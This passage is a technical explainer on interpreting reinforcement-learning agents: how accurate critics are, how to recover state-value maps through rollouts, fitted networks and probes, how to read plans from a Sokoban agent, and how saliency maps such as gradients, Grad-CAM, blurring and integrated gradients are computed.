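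A soft Q-network and a policy network can therefore differ by only one number per state. Training penalises errors in that number for the soft Q-network, but the policy network can set it to anything. Nachum and colleagues also built an agent in which a single network supplies both the policy and V, so it needs no separate critic. Their agent shows that policy-gradient training does not prevent an agent's logits from encoding value.

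The formula is less useful for an agent that someone else has trained. It requires a known temperature above zero, training that has come close to the optimum, and a network flexible enough to represent the result. Many agents fail the first requirement because their designers set the entropy bonus to zero.

### How accurate critics are

Most policy-gradient agents have a critic, and its output is the obvious source for a value map. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) reports a well-known early test of whether such critics are right. They trained agents to move simulated robots, using PPO and a related method, TRPO. The actor and critic each had two hidden layers of 64 units, and λ was 0.95.

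They tested the critic on states and actions that it had not seen in training. Its error was small when measured against its training target, but about 50% when measured against the returns on Walker2d, a task in which a two-legged figure learns to walk. The training target contains the critic's own earlier predictions, so a critic can match it well while both are wrong. On the training data, the error against the returns was also small, so the critics had fitted those situations without learning values that carried over to new ones. This matters for a map because it usually includes states that the agent did not visit in its latest runs.

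Ilyas and colleagues also replaced the critic with a much better baseline, fitted to five million state-action pairs from the current policy. It reduced the noise in the gradient far more than the critic did. But agents with the ordinary critic still earned almost ten times as much reward as agents with no baseline. A critic can therefore help training even when its predictions are inaccurate. If a state is worth 300 and the critic predicts 150, subtracting the prediction halves the number that multiplies the update, but a state-value map would show the state at half its true value.

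These results describe particular agents from 2018, and later work shows that critic accuracy depends heavily on how the critic is trained. In *Improving Deep Policy Gradients with Value Function Search*, Marchesini and Amato (2023) periodically made several copies of the critic, added small or large random changes to them, and kept whichever had the lowest error on recent data. At regular points in training on Hopper, a one-legged robot, they compared the critics' predictions with the actual returns of 1,000 complete episodes. The selected critics were consistently more accurate than those of ordinary PPO. PPO's final return also rose by an average of 26% over five tasks, including a rise from 2,287 to 2,878 on Hopper. They plotted each critic's error as a mean squared error divided by the number of steps, not as a percentage of the return, so their results can't be used to update the 50%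 figure.

A simpler remedy is to train the critic for longer. Wang, Zhang and Gao (2025), in *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient*, noted that popular libraries default to between 5 and 80 critic updates per round of data. When they trained PPO on Hopper with fewer updates, by using one large batch instead of many small ones, the critic's error was large and the agent failed to learn a good policy. Increasing only the number of critic updates let a basic policy-gradient method match or beat PPO on all the standard control tasks they tried. Two agents trained by nominally the same method can therefore have critics of very different quality because of a setting that few descriptions of an agent mention.

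How accurately a critic learns value also depends on the environment. *Continuous-Time Policy Gradient from Discrete Data* (2026) trained a critic on a steering problem in which the agent starts with different headings and must reach a high-reward region, then compared the critic's value map with one calculated from sampled runs. The high-value regions and contour lines were nearly identical for all the headings tested, and the critic stayed accurate as the policy improved. The state in this problem has few variables, so the critic had a fairly simple function to learn.

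In *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained PPO agents on frozen lakes of increasing size, where chance affected the agent's moves. The only reward was 1 for reaching the goal, so the true value of a tile was the probability of getting there from it. As the lake grew, the critic's map became less accurate, and differences between neighbouring tiles faded. All training settings stayed the same, so the larger environment caused the decline, at least under a fixed training budget.

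Li and colleagues trace part of this flattening to the critic's loss. If the only reward comes at the end, with γ and λ both equal to 1, every state in a run has the same training target R, the final outcome. For a run of T steps with predictions v₁ to v_T and average prediction v̄, the loss splits into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t (v_t - R)^2 = (\bar{v} - R)^2 + \frac{1}{T}\sum_t (v_t - \bar{v})^2$$

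The second part is the variance of the predictions within the run, so the loss directly penalises predicting different values for different states. In a successful run with predictions of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the average loss is 0.31, but predicting 0.5 in all three states would reduce it to 0.25. This would not matter with unlimited runs and a separate prediction for each state, because the loss over all runs through a state would still be lowest at its true value. But a real critic has limited data and shares weights across states. Neighbouring states also tend to push those weights in similar directions, which Li and colleagues identify as another cause of flattening.

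They found the same pattern in language models, their main subject. Other measurements of language-model critics vary widely. In *VinePPO* (2024), the critic ranked possible next steps with near-chance accuracy for most of training. In *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), the critic reached a final explained variance of 0.79.

Explained variance is a common measure of critic quality and needs some care when the aim is a map. It is defined as

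$$\mathrm{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(R - V)}{\mathrm{Var}(R)}$$

The maximum explained variance is 1, and a critic that always predicts the average outcome scores 0. Adding 100 to every prediction leaves the score unchanged, because a constant shift does not affect variance. A critic with a high score can therefore produce a map with the right pattern and the wrong numbers. The score is also an average over the states the agent visits, so it is weak evidence about the rest of the map. Comparing the critic's predictions with the average return of repeated runs from chosen states, as Li and colleagues did, tests both the numbers and the rest of the map.

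### Training without a critic

Some recent methods avoid these problems by having no critic. The best known is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which developers use mainly to train language models. The agent attempts the same task several times from the same starting point, and the average result of the group serves as the baseline. If attempt i receives a reward R_i, its advantage is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_N)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1, \dots, R_N)}$$

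Suppose a model answers a question eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every step of an answer gets the same advantage, so training also reinforces any mistaken steps in a right answer. If all eight answers are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

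The group mean includes the result of the attempt being compared with it, so it is not quite the kind of baseline used in the proof above. Before the division by the standard deviation, including that result only multiplies the expected gradient by (N − 1)/N, or 7/8 for a group of eight, and leaves its direction unchanged. RLOO, a similar method, avoids this shrinkage by comparing each attempt with the mean of the others.

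The group mean also estimates value. A mean of 0.25 estimates the model's chance of success from the starting state, which is V for that state when the only reward comes at the end. GRPO uses the mean to calculate the advantages and then discards it. It doesn't estimate the value of intermediate states, and it leaves no value network after training. Making a state-value map of such an agent therefore requires getting the values another way, for example by running the agent repeatedly from each state on the map.

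## Recovering a value map from an agent that does not output one

A policy has a value in every state, even if no network outputs it. For a policy-gradient agent, researchers can take these values from a critic, measure them in a simulator, train a new network to predict them, or look for them in the policy network's hidden activity. They can also map the actions the policy favours instead. The table compares these methods for one map of a 50 by 50 grid.

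| Method | What it needs | Cost of the map |
|---|---|---|
| Plot the critic | A saved critic | 2,500 network evaluations |
| Average the returns of rollouts | The reward, and a simulator that can start in any state | About 50 million steps |
| Fit a new value network | Many recorded runs with their rewards | The runs and the training, then 2,500 evaluations |
| Probe the policy network | Its hidden activity, and usually known values to train on | As above, with a much smaller model to train |
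| Draw the policy's actions | The policy network | 2,500 network evaluations, but no values |

### Plotting the critic

If the agent was trained with a critic and the critic was saved, computing the value map takes little more than a loop over the cells. The loop places the agent on each cell, generates the observation it would receive there, feeds that observation to the critic and colours the cell by the output.

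A post on the blog EFAVDB plots the outputs of an actor-critic agent as it walks around a grid world. The agent earns a reward of 1 for using its "toggle" action in front of an unopened gift, which is red and turns grey once opened. The critic's value tends to spike when the agent is right in front of an unopened gift, and the actor's probability for the toggle action rises at the same time. In one stretch of about 30 frames, the agent is stuck at a gift it has already opened.

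This plot follows a single run over time. A map of the grid would have to fix which gifts are still unopened, so a room with three gifts would need eight maps. The blog suggests giving the agent a memory to improve its play. If the critic shared that memory, the value it gives a cell could also depend on what the agent observed on its way there.

Critics can be inaccurate, especially in states that the agent rarely visits, and they do not always fail in the same way as the policy. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent playing CoinRun, a platform game, in levels that differ from its training levels. The actor moves as far right as it can, including past walls, but the critic gives its highest values to states in which the agent is touching a wall it has not yet passed. If the actor followed these values, the agent would stay at the wall or go back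 to it. A map of this critic would therefore peak at places that the agent leaves as soon as it can.

### Running the policy from every cell

A state's value is the average return from that state, so the most direct method is to measure it. For each cell, the simulator starts the agent there many times, and each time the policy acts until the run, or rollout, ends or reaches a step limit. The average return over these rollouts sets the cell's colour on the map. The method does not depend on the agent's internals, so it works the same way for REINFORCE, PPO and DQN.

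With 100 rollouts per cell and 200 steps per rollout, a 50 by 50 grid costs

$$2{,}500 \times 100 \times 200 = 50{,}000{,}000 \text{ steps}$$

These 50 million steps are a quarter of the 200 million used to train the maze-solving mouse that Mini and colleagues studied. They would take about 83 minutes in a simulator that runs 10,000 steps per second, but 29 days on a real robot that takes 20 steps per second, not counting the time to put the robot back in position 250,000 times.

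Even 100 rollouts leave visible noise. Suppose the only reward is 1 for success, without discounting, and two neighbouring cells have true values of 0.70 and 0.75. The measured averages have a standard error of about 0.045 each, so the two cells would be ranked in the wrong order about one time in five. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of rollouts, so getting it below 0.01 everywhere could take 2,500 rollouts per cell, or 1.25 billion steps in total. The step limit adds an error that more rollouts do not reduce. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward at step 200 still has 13% of its full weight, so stopping there makes cells far from the goal look too pale.

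If the environment and the policy are both deterministic, one rollout per cell is enough, and the total falls to 500,000 steps. Reusing rollouts also saves steps, because the return from each cell a rollout passes through is a sample for that cell, although this helps least in the corners that the agent avoids.

If the rules of the environment are known, the value map can be computed without rollouts, because the policy network's action probabilities supply the rest of what the Bellman equations need. The mouse's maze has at most 25 by 25 squares, and the network has no memory, so its probabilities depend only on the current image. One could run the network once with the mouse on each open square and put the probabilities into at most 625 linear equations. Solving them would give the agent's exact value map without a critic.

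Rollout maps already exist for small driving problems. *Glyph-Based Visual Analysis of Q-Learning Based Action Policy Ensembles on Racetrack*, by Groß, Klauck and colleagues, describes an earlier tool called TraceVis, which colours each starting state by results from repeated runs, such as the probability of reaching the goal. That probability equals the state value if the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal and there is no discounting. In Racetrack, a car moves on a slippery grid, and each action changes its velocity by at most one unit in each direction. The state is only position and velocity, so a user can choose a velocity and view a map of positions.

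This stops working when other cars share the road. In *Visual Analysis of Action Policy Behavior*, Gros, Groß and colleagues added traffic to the same game, which makes the number of states grow exponentially with the number of cars. They considered it very unclear how to extend the earlier maps to this setting. Their own map shows, for each position, how many moments in a set of recorded runs were crashes or one to three steps from a possible crash. It combines all the traffic situations that occurred there, so a dark cell may be dangerous only when a car is coming. In a study with 68 students, those who had the full tool, including this map, found about 15% more correct examples of specified situations than those who saw only the recorded runs. The difference was not statistically significant when the students had to classify situations that the researchers had chosen.

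For an agent with memory, one also has to decide what the memory contains when a rollout starts. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained such an agent on a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. Feeding it the first observation for six extra steps before letting it move raised its success rate by 4.7%. The same arrangement of boxes therefore has a higher value if the agent has had time to process it, and a map made from rollouts that start with a blank memory would show the lower value.

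### Fitting a value network after training

One can record many runs of the finished policy and train a new network to predict the return from the state, instead of measuring each cell separately. Each recorded state comes with only one noisy return, but the prediction that minimizes squared error is the average return, which is the state's value. For example, if a state leads to returns of 0 and 1 equally often, the best prediction is 0.5. The values to learn stay fixed because the policy no longer changes, whereas an ordinary critic has to keep up with a policy that changes throughout training.

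*Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) gives an example, also in Sokoban. The researchers trained an agent for a billion steps, and it then solved close to 60% of its levels. They used this agent to generate 100 million frame-return pairs and trained a separate network on them. The network's error was about the same on new frames as on the training frames, and the researchers did not expect more data to help much. They built the network for a search algorithm and drew no maps with it. But such a network can map any level with one evaluation per square, whereas the rollout method needs 50 million steps to map a single level.

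The new network can also take a different input from the agent. In this case it took a symbolic grid marking the contents of each square, instead of pixels, because this made learning easier. If an agent has a limited view, the new network could take the full state and distinguish situations that look identical to the agent.

This method's test frames come from the same agent as its training frames, so a low test error is no evidence about states the agent avoids. If an agent in the four-cell corridor always starts in cell 2 and moves right, the recordings never include cells 3 and 4, and the network's values there are unreliable. Starting the runs in random states fixes this where the simulator allows it. Otherwise, the agent can take some random actions before the policy takes over, with returns recorded only from that point on. Including the random actions in the returns would give the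 value of a partly random policy.

### Probing the policy's hidden activity

A fitted network shows what a state is worth under the policy, but not whether the policy network itself contains this information. A probe addresses the second question. If h(s) is the list of activations in one layer when the agent is in state s, a linear probe estimates the value as

$$\hat v(s) = w \cdot h(s) + b$$

Training adjusts only the weights w and the constant b, not the policy network. The labels can be measured returns or a critic's outputs.

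Dumas, Laurito and colleagues, in *Finding the estimate of the value of a state in RL agents*, tried to recover state values from PPO agents that played Pong against each other. They mostly studied an agent whose actor and critic were separate networks. They adapted contrast-consistent search to train a probe without labels. Because one player's gain in Pong is the other's loss, they recorded each moment of a game from both players' sides and trained the probe so that its two outputs added up to zero. Another term in the loss penalised the trivial solution of always outputting zero.

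In late layers of the critic, this probe recovered the value. In the policy network, its output instead tracked which side the ball was on or approaching. These features meet the same condition as value because a ball on one player's side is not on the other's, so scores of +1 and −1 also add up to zero. The method cannot single out value if another feature with this symmetry is more prominent in the activity.

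Dumas and colleagues then trained supervised probes with the critic's outputs as labels, and these did recover value from the policy network. However, they did not report how closely the probes matched either the critic or actual returns. The critic's predictions stayed nearly level until the ball had passed the paddle, so a probe could match them fairly well from the ball's position. For single-player games, Klassert proposes in the comments training probes on the returns of the policy and of noisier versions of it, then checking them against the returns of new runs. This would remove the dependence on the critic.

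A successful probe does not show that the policy uses the value. Suppose an agent in the four-cell corridor moves right in every cell, and one of its hidden units is active in proportion to the cell number. The values of cells 1 to 4 are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729. A probe that computes 1.0855 − 0.0903 × (cell number) comes within 0.005 of all four and explains 99.8% of their variance. But the unit encodes only the agent's position, which the policy does not use.

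One safeguard is to compare the probe with a benchmark that uses only the state. *Hidden States as Value Gradients* (2026) does this for agents with memory, probing for the gradient of the optimal value, which describes how value changes as each part of the state changes. The benchmark is a linear model that predicts this gradient from the true state. An agent whose memory tracked the state perfectly and held nothing else could do no better. When an extra training loss pushed the hidden activity towards the critic's value gradient, every type of network but one beat the benchmark.

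Another safeguard is to change the activity and watch the behaviour. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) uses both kinds of check for probes that read which of several states a hidden process is in. It scores them by

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{acc} - \text{maj}}{1 - \text{maj}}$$

where acc is the probe's accuracy on new data and maj is the accuracy of always guessing the most common state. A probe that is right 90% of the time scores only 0.5 if the most common state accounts for 80% of the data. The researchers then shift the activity in the direction that the probe reads and check whether the agent's preferred action changes as predicted. A shift of the same size in a random direction serves as the comparison. The same test would work for a value probe, provided one can predict how the action should change. Raising the value of the current state is not enough for this, because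 it need not favour any action over another.

Taufeeque and colleagues trained probes to predict the critic's output from the hidden activity of their Sokoban agent, which forms a 10 by 10 grid matching the board. Probes that took in the whole grid explained between 97.7% and 99.7% of the variance, depending on the layer, and averaging the activity over the board first made little difference. Probes that took in one square at a time explained only 41.0% to 79.2%, and their outputs showed no visible pattern of values for different plans. Taufeeque and colleagues think the whole-board probes were accurate because they indirectly counted the squares the agent was going to step on. Each step lowers the return by 0.1, so this number almost determines the return. The actor and critic also share this network, so its activity has to contain the information the critic uses, whether or not the actor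 uses it.

Probes could be especially useful for language models trained without a critic. In *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026), a probe replaces the critic during training by predicting the expected reward for a question from the model's own hidden activity. This gives one value per question. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) instead estimates a value at each step of an answer. According to the paper, a probe trained directly on the final reward can rely on fixed features of the question. A probe that picked up only how hard a question looked, for example, would give the same value throughout the answer. The paper therefore trains the value at each step towards the value at the next, to make the estimates consistent along the answer.

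### Mapping the policy's actions

A policy network already has action probabilities for every cell, and these need no labels, rewards or further training. To draw them, Mini and colleagues ran their network once with the mouse on each open square and plotted an arrow with the components

$$x = \pi(\text{right}|s) - \pi(\text{left}|s), \qquad y = \pi(\text{up}|s) - \pi(\text{down}|s)$$

They preferred this to watching sample runs, which are noisy and make it hard to remember what the mouse did in each part of the maze.

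The five probabilities add up to 1, so they take four numbers to specify, and the arrow has only two. For example, a square where the mouse goes left or right with equal probability has no arrow, and neither does a square where it always stands still.

Arrows also don't show how much the choice of action matters. Groß and colleagues found that showing only the chosen action in Racetrack hides cases where other actions are almost as good. Because their agents used Q-learning, the researchers could add symbols showing the Q-values of all nine actions. One could draw a policy-gradient agent's action probabilities the same way, but a probability of 0.9 for one action doesn't show whether the alternative would add one step or cause a crash.

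An arrow map shows where the policy leads. The mouse's arrows point to the cheese from nearby squares, but elsewhere they mostly follow a path towards the top right. A map of optimal values would not show this tendency.

The mouse's choices also depend on the straight-line distance to the cheese, even though the discounted reward depends only on the walking distance. The policy is therefore not simply choosing the route with the higher return. Mini and colleagues took about 5,000 mazes with a fork between the route to the cheese and the route to the corner. Three distances predicted whether the mouse would reach the cheese with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always predicting that it would. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese made a difference even after they accounted for the walking distance.

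Mini and colleagues next looked for the activity behind these choices. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations laid out like the maze. They identified 11 channels that are active where the cheese is, and replaced the activity in these channels with activity from another maze. The mouse's most likely action at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly through the location of the cheese, with some influence from other features.

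Setting just one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value often sent the mouse to the corresponding part of the maze. To measure this, the researchers targeted every square in turn and calculated how readily the policy travelled there, on a scale from 0 to 1. In 13 by 13 mazes, the average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the actual cheese to the square worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network must also respond to the cheese's location.

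They also recorded the network's activity with and without the cheese and subtracted the difference from its activity while the mouse was running. In a typical arrow map, the arrows near the cheese then turned away from it, as if it were not there. Adding the difference instead did not make the mouse seek the cheese more.

The dedicated cheese channels may be particular to a task with one goal. *How Does an Agent with Multiple Goals Choose a Target?*, a summary of a master's thesis, studies a PPO agent in Heist, a maze game in which the agent collects up to three keys and then a gem. The same channels respond to all the keys, at different strengths, and no key has a channel of its own. In a maze with no locks, the agent went to the blue key first in 93% of runs. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer sent it to the green key in 94%. Many of the edits pushed activations far outside their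 normal range, so they are weaker evidence of how the network normally works. A more natural edit, setting the activity in some regions of the maze to zero, kept the agent out of those regions in every trial. The thesis covers one environment, and most of its results come from a single saved version of the agent.

### Reading plans from a Sokoban agent

Arrow maps usually show what the agent would do if it were on each square now. Sokoban researchers have also drawn arrow maps of what the agent is going to do later in the current run, using probes to read the arrows from its hidden activity.

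*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that learned Sokoban without a built-in model of the game's rules. Its DRC network keeps a memory laid out like the board and updates it three times before each move. For every square, one probe predicts whether the agent will step onto it again, and from which direction. Another predicts whether the agent will push a box off it, and in which direction. Each probe reads 32 activations at that square and has only 160 weights, so it has little capacity to work out the plan itself. The probes scored far higher than similar probes that read the raw board. When the researchers held the agent still for the first five steps, the predictions improved with each internal update, although the board had not changed.

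To test whether the agent uses this activity, they built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to squares on the short route, and its direction for the long route's first move at the start of that route. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. Interventions on the agent's own path succeeded in 90.1% to 98.8% of cases, depending on the layer, compared with 27.8% to 33.7% for random directions. Interventions on a box's path succeeded in 56.2% to 80.6% of cases, compared with 4.1% to 31.5% for random directions.

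The test used 200 specially built levels for each of the two kinds of path. On difficult standard levels, Taufeeque and colleagues found that a probe's accuracy does not always match its influence on the agent's behaviour. They measured accuracy by F1, which combines the share of a probe's positive predictions that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. To measure influence, they edited the activity to change each probe's output and counted how often the agent's behaviour changed to match. In the best-case column, an edit counts as successful if it works for any suitable alternative.

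| Probe | F1 | Average effect of edits | Best-case effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box moves next | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target comes next | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The probe for the next box is more accurate than the one for the agent's direction, but editing activations along either probe rarely changes what the agent does. A map built from these probes can therefore predict behaviour well without showing what causes it.

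In a follow-up, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced part of the problem to the probes, which had given weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan as well as to those that hold it. They inspected all 96 channels in the network's memory and found that 59 hold the planned paths. For example, a high activation in a "right" channel marks a square from which the agent or a box will move right. One can draw the plan directly from these channels, without a probe. Editing the box channels changed the agent's action in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% for the box probe. Editing the channels for the agent's own movements did so in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for the corresponding probe.

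Erasing what the 59 path channels had carried over from the previous step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Doing so to 37 randomly chosen path channels still reduced it by 41.3%, so the difference is not just due to there being more path channels.

These channels resemble action values in some respects. Activity spreads backwards from the targets and forwards from the boxes. Obstacles produce negative activity, which spreads back along a path and can erase it. Where two paths conflict, the stronger one suppresses the other. But the activations do not include the penalty of 0.1 per step, so a long path can be as strongly active as a short one. The agent usually takes the shorter path because that path connects the box to the target first. Taufeeque and colleagues exploited this to make the agent take the longer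 of two paths. Colouring the board by these activations would therefore show the agent's intended route, but not the return it can expect. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the critic estimates value by counting the active squares, which would mean that the value estimate comes from the plan rather than the reverse.

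## How a saliency map is computed

A saliency method treats the agent's network as a function f(x), where x is the pixels of one observation and the output is a single number that the researcher picks, such as the logit of one action or the critic's estimate of V. The choice of output affects what the map means, but the calculation is the same. The calculation also doesn't depend on the training algorithm, so a map takes as much computation for a REINFORCE agent as for a DQN agent with a network of the same size.

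The methods differ greatly in how much computation they need. The table gives approximate amounts for one frame of 80 by 80 pixels. A forward pass runs the network from the observation to the output. A backward pass works from the output back to the pixels and takes about as long as a forward pass or somewhat longer.

| Method | Cost of one map |
|---|---|
| Gradient, guided backpropagation | 1 forward and 1 backward pass |
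| Grad-CAM | 1 forward pass and part of a backward pass |
| Local blur, every 5 pixels | 257 forward passes |
| Integrated gradients | 20 to 300 forward and backward passes |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 1 forward and 1 backward pass |
| Object masking | 1 forward pass, plus 1 per object |
| Shapley values for 256 patches | About 256 forward passes per sampled ordering |
| Attention built into the agent | 1 forward pass |

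### Gradients

The gradient of f at a pixel is the rate at which the output changes when that pixel changes very slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, turned it into a map for image classifiers:

$$M_{ij} = \max_c \left| \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ijc}} \right|$$

Here i and j give the pixel's position and c its colour channel. The absolute value treats increases and decreases alike, and the maximum reduces the three colour channels to one number. The justification for using the gradient starts from a linear function, f(x) = w·x + b, in which the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. Very close to a given image, a nonlinear network behaves almost like a linear function, with the gradient as its weights.

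A single backward pass gives the derivatives for all 6,400 pixels at once. In *Achieving efficient interpretability of reinforcement learning via policy distillation*, Xing, Nagata and colleagues (2023) measured a computation time of 0.0021 seconds per map for a driving agent trained with PPO.

Gradient maps tend to be noisy. In *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020) found that the noise often mixed with the important features in two video games. Greydanus and colleagues suggest a reason: the gradient describes the pixel changes that would move the output most, and these may not resemble anything that can happen in the game. SmoothGrad reduces the noise by averaging the gradients of several copies of the image, each with random noise added. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement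 Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) used 20 copies, which takes about 20 times as much computation per map.

Averaging does not help much with another fault, called saturation. Take the function

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \min(1,\; x_1 + x_2)$$

at the input (0.9, 0.6). The sum is 1.5, so the output is at its ceiling of 1. A small change to either input leaves it there, and both gradients are exactly zero, although the output would be 0 without the two inputs. A critic could behave like this if it had two signs that success was near and either was almost enough to push its estimate to the maximum. A gradient map would leave both signs dark.

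Multiplying the gradient by the input, a common variant, still gives zero here and also creates sudden jumps in the scores. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives the example of a unit that outputs nothing until its input exceeds 10 and then outputs the excess. At an input of 10.01, the output is only 0.01, but the variant gives the input a score of 10.01.

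### Guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM

Guided backpropagation cleans up the picture by changing the backward pass. Most image networks consist largely of ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. If z is the number that entered a ReLU in the forward pass and g is the signal that reaches it in the backward pass, the two methods send back

$$\text{gradient: } g \cdot 1[z>0] \qquad\quad \text{guided: } g \cdot 1[z>0] \cdot 1[g>0]$$

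where 1[·] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The guided version therefore also discards every negative signal. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), which introduced the method, reports cleaner pictures than those of an earlier technique, the deconvolutional network.

Guided backpropagation produces cleaner maps, but they are not necessarily more accurate. They no longer show the gradient of f, and they can miss inputs that lower the output. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) showed that the method essentially recovers part of the input image, regardless of the network's decision. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) shows that, for a photograph of a cat and a dog, the maps for "cat" and "dog" look nearly the same.

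Rosynski and colleagues dispute that this makes the method useless for game-playing agents. One of their networks, which had separate branches for state value and advantage, scored well, but guided backpropagation gave strong, chaotic signals in the value branch. These signals led them to two programming errors in that branch, so the maps did depend on what the network had learned. That is enough to find a broken branch, but not to show that a bright object influenced a particular action.

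Grad-CAM stops the backward pass at a convolutional layer, whose channels are small grids laid out like the image. It first gives each channel k a weight, the average gradient of the output over the Z cells of that channel's grid A^k. It then adds up the weighted grids and removes negative values:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

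The maps for "cat" and "dog" now highlight different animals, but they are coarse. Selvaraju and colleagues usually applied the method to the last convolutional layer, which had a grid of 14 by 14 cells in their classifiers. In the Atari agents of Greydanus and colleagues, four layers each halve the width and height of the 80 by 80 frame, so the last grid has only 5 by 5 cells. A ball a few pixels wide would highlight a whole cell of 16 by 16 pixels. An earlier layer gives a finer map, and Rosynski and colleagues got their best results from the first layer. Even with that layer, Grad-CAM often produced inverted maps, and in the game Seaquest it failed to highlight the oxygen bar.

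### Blurring part of the frame

Perturbation methods change part of the image and run the network again. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) did this for image classifiers by covering portions of the picture. A plain grey square also adds something new to the image, namely a patch of colour with sharp edges, and the network may react to that. Greydanus and colleagues therefore blur the region instead:

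$$\Phi(I, i, j) = I \odot (1 - M) + A \odot M$$

I is the frame, A is a blurred copy of the whole frame, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. M is a mask with values between 0 and 1. The result shows the blurred copy where M is near 1 and the original where M is near 0. The mask is a bell-shaped spot centred on pixel (i, j) with a variance of 25 (a standard deviation of 5 pixels). If M equals 1 at the centre, it falls to 0.61 5 pixels away and 0.14 10 pixels away, so the blurred spot has no visible edge. Blurring the ball in Pong this way makes its position less certain without adding a new object to the screen.

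The score of the location is half the squared difference between the outputs before and after the blur:

$$S_\pi(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi_u(I) - \pi_u(I') \rVert^2, \qquad S_V(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(V(I) - V(I')\big)^2$$

Here I′ is the blurred frame and π_u stands for all the logits. If the blur changes three logits from (2, 1, 0) to (1.5, 1.2, 0), the score is ½ × (0.25 + 0.04) = 0.145. Using the logits gave sharper maps than using the action probabilities. Xing and colleagues instead compute the KL divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another, between the action probabilities before and after the blur. These scores are never negative, so the map shows that a region matters but not in which direction.

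Scoring every pixel of an 80 by 80 frame would take 6,400 perturbed passes. Greydanus and colleagues instead score one location every 5 pixels in each direction. This gives a 16 by 16 grid, which takes 256 perturbed passes plus one pass on the original frame. They then enlarge the grid to the size of the frame. Their network outputs the logits and the value together, so they can compute both maps from the same passes. For the driving agent, Xing and colleagues measured 0.97 seconds per blur map, about 460 times as long as a gradient map took on the same machine. The car's camera took a picture every 0.05 seconds, so about 19 new frames arrived while the computer computed one map.

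They also tested whether the slower maps are better, using a small room in which a red agent must fetch a green object. They counted the agent and the target as important and the empty floor as unimportant, and left out walls and distractors. The measure, AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen important spot is brighter than a randomly chosen unimportant one. Blurring scored 0.989, the plain gradient 0.840 and Grad-CAM 0.686, but guided backpropagation scored highest of the four, at 0.993. Because the floor is empty, a method that only outlined every object would also do well. The scores therefore show which maps match what people expect to see, and are weaker evidence about what the network uses.

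Blurring can also miss information the network uses. In a region of uniform colour, the blurred copy is identical to the original, so the score is zero even if the network relies on that region being empty. The size of the blurred spot has to suit the objects, and Xing and colleagues used a different radius in each of their three environments. For an agent with memory, Greydanus and colleagues blur only the current frame, so an object may look unimportant if the agent has already stored the object's position in memory.

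### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients deal with saturation by collecting gradients along a path instead of at one point. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, start from a baseline x′ that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image, and move in a straight line to the actual input x. Input i receives

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

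For the saturating function and a baseline of (0, 0), the path passes through the points (0.9α, 0.6α). The sum of the two coordinates, 1.5α, reaches the ceiling at α = 2/3. The gradient with respect to each input is 1 up to that point and 0 after it, so the attributions are 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6 for the first input and 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4 for the second. The table compares these attributions with the plain gradient and with a perturbation that sets one input at a time to zero.

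| Scores for the two inputs | At (0.9, 0.6) | At (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Fall in output when one input is set to zero | 0.4 and 0.1 | 0 and 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

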